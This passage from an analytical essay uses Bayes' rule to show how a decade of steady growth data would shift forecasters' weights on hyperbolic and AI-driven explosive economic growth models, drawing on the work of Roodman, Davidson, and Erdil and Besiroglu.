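In principle, each further year of growth data should shift the weights. Suppose a forecaster gives hyperbolic growth a weight of 20%, and the world economy then grows by 3% a year for a decade. Suppose too that such a decade is 10% likely if hyperbolic growth is the right model, and 80% likely otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.02/0.66 = 3%.

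If the whole 20% had been on Roodman's model and the weight it lost went to status-quo growth, the headline would fall by 16 percentage points. No theoretical argument in the literature has had an effect that large.

The result depends on the assumed 10% chance of a slow decade. That figure is reasonable for Roodman's model, whose fitted growth rate was already about 7% in 2019. It is much too low for the growth multiplier model, which starts from the recent rate of 3.5%. A single draw of 0.9, the latest multiplier on its list, would give growth of about 3.2%. If a slow decade is 60% likely under that model, a weight of 20% falls only to 16%. Roodman also finds it hard to rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from a longer acceleration. Anyone who believes this should not be very surprised by ten more years of steady growth.

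Davidson's reply is more fundamental. He thinks slow growth since 1900 confirms that the hyperbolic models' predictions hold only while labour can be accumulated, and so isn't evidence against the models themselves. On this view, a believer in the feedback loop should expect 3% growth in a decade when people still do most of the work.

The same calculation can include the reply if the 20% is split evenly between an unconditional version, in which growth accelerates whatever happens, and a conditional version, in which it accelerates only once AI can replace workers. The slow decade is 10% likely under the unconditional version and 80% likely under the conditional one. It therefore lowers the unconditional version's weight from 10% to 1.4% and raises the conditional version's slightly, from 10% to 11%. Hyperbolic growth keeps a total weight of about 12% rather than 3%, nearly all of it on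 the version that requires AI.

This seems largely right, but it makes the theory hard to test. If slow growth before the AI arrives cannot count against the feedback loop, the evidence for the loop has to come mostly from before 1880, where the data are worst. Another possible explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that research became much harder in the 20th century. Davidson thinks the demographic transition is the better explanation. In several of the models he studied, growth would have kept accelerating despite the harder research if population had still risen with output. He admits it's reasonable to be unsure.

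A decade without labour-replacing AI would still affect the headline through the arrival forecast. If Davidson's 45% arrival forecast were spread evenly over 2021 to 2080, ten years without the AI would lower it to about 40%, which would lower his headline by just under 3 points. This unrealistically assumes that the decade brought no other news about AI.

Growth data are quite strong evidence against the richest economies accelerating to 30% growth by 2100 along their current curve. For growth in income per person to rise from 2% to 30% in 75 years on a smooth hyperbolic path, B would have to be about 0.62, which implies growth of about 0.9% a century ago. But American income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate of about 1.8% for 150 years. An explosion this century would therefore require something new, and the past century's growth figures contain little information about what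 would happen once it arrived.

Davidson points out that American data would fit Frankel's model very well with the exponent on capital at exactly 1, the value for constant growth, but just as well with an exponent slightly above or below it. Before seeing the data, most people would spread their probability over a range of values and give very little to exactly 1. Someone who believed the model would therefore expect growth to explode or fade away eventually, though not necessarily this century.

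Economists have also tested growth theories against each other. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, in which semi-endogenous models fit data on output, productivity and research better than their rivals. They also say the theory correctly implies that long-run growth should be close to the rate of population growth, on the order of 3% a year. But they would still give some weight to accounts in which institutions, such as property rights, are the deeper cause of growth, which makes them less confident that more AI workers would be enough for explosive growth. Davidson is more pessimistic about the tests, saying they often give conflicting results.

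Better tests of this sort would mostly shift weight between semi-endogenous and status-quo growth. In the simple mixture, shifting 10 points between them changes the headline by 1 to 4 points. If both families imply an explosion once the AI arrives, the shift has no effect. The evidence that economists can collect most easily therefore concerns the weights that affect the headline least.

More useful evidence would come from the economy while AI is automating it. Davidson suggests watching capital's share of income, which had risen by 5% in the 20 years to 2021. Even if that means 5 percentage points, the share would take 140 years at that pace to rise from 40% to the 75% threshold in his model of partial automation. A much faster rise would be a reason to raise the conditional explosion probability, even before GWP growth changed. But the threshold does not apply generally, so a share that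 stayed near 40% would be weaker evidence against an explosion than a rapid rise would be for one.
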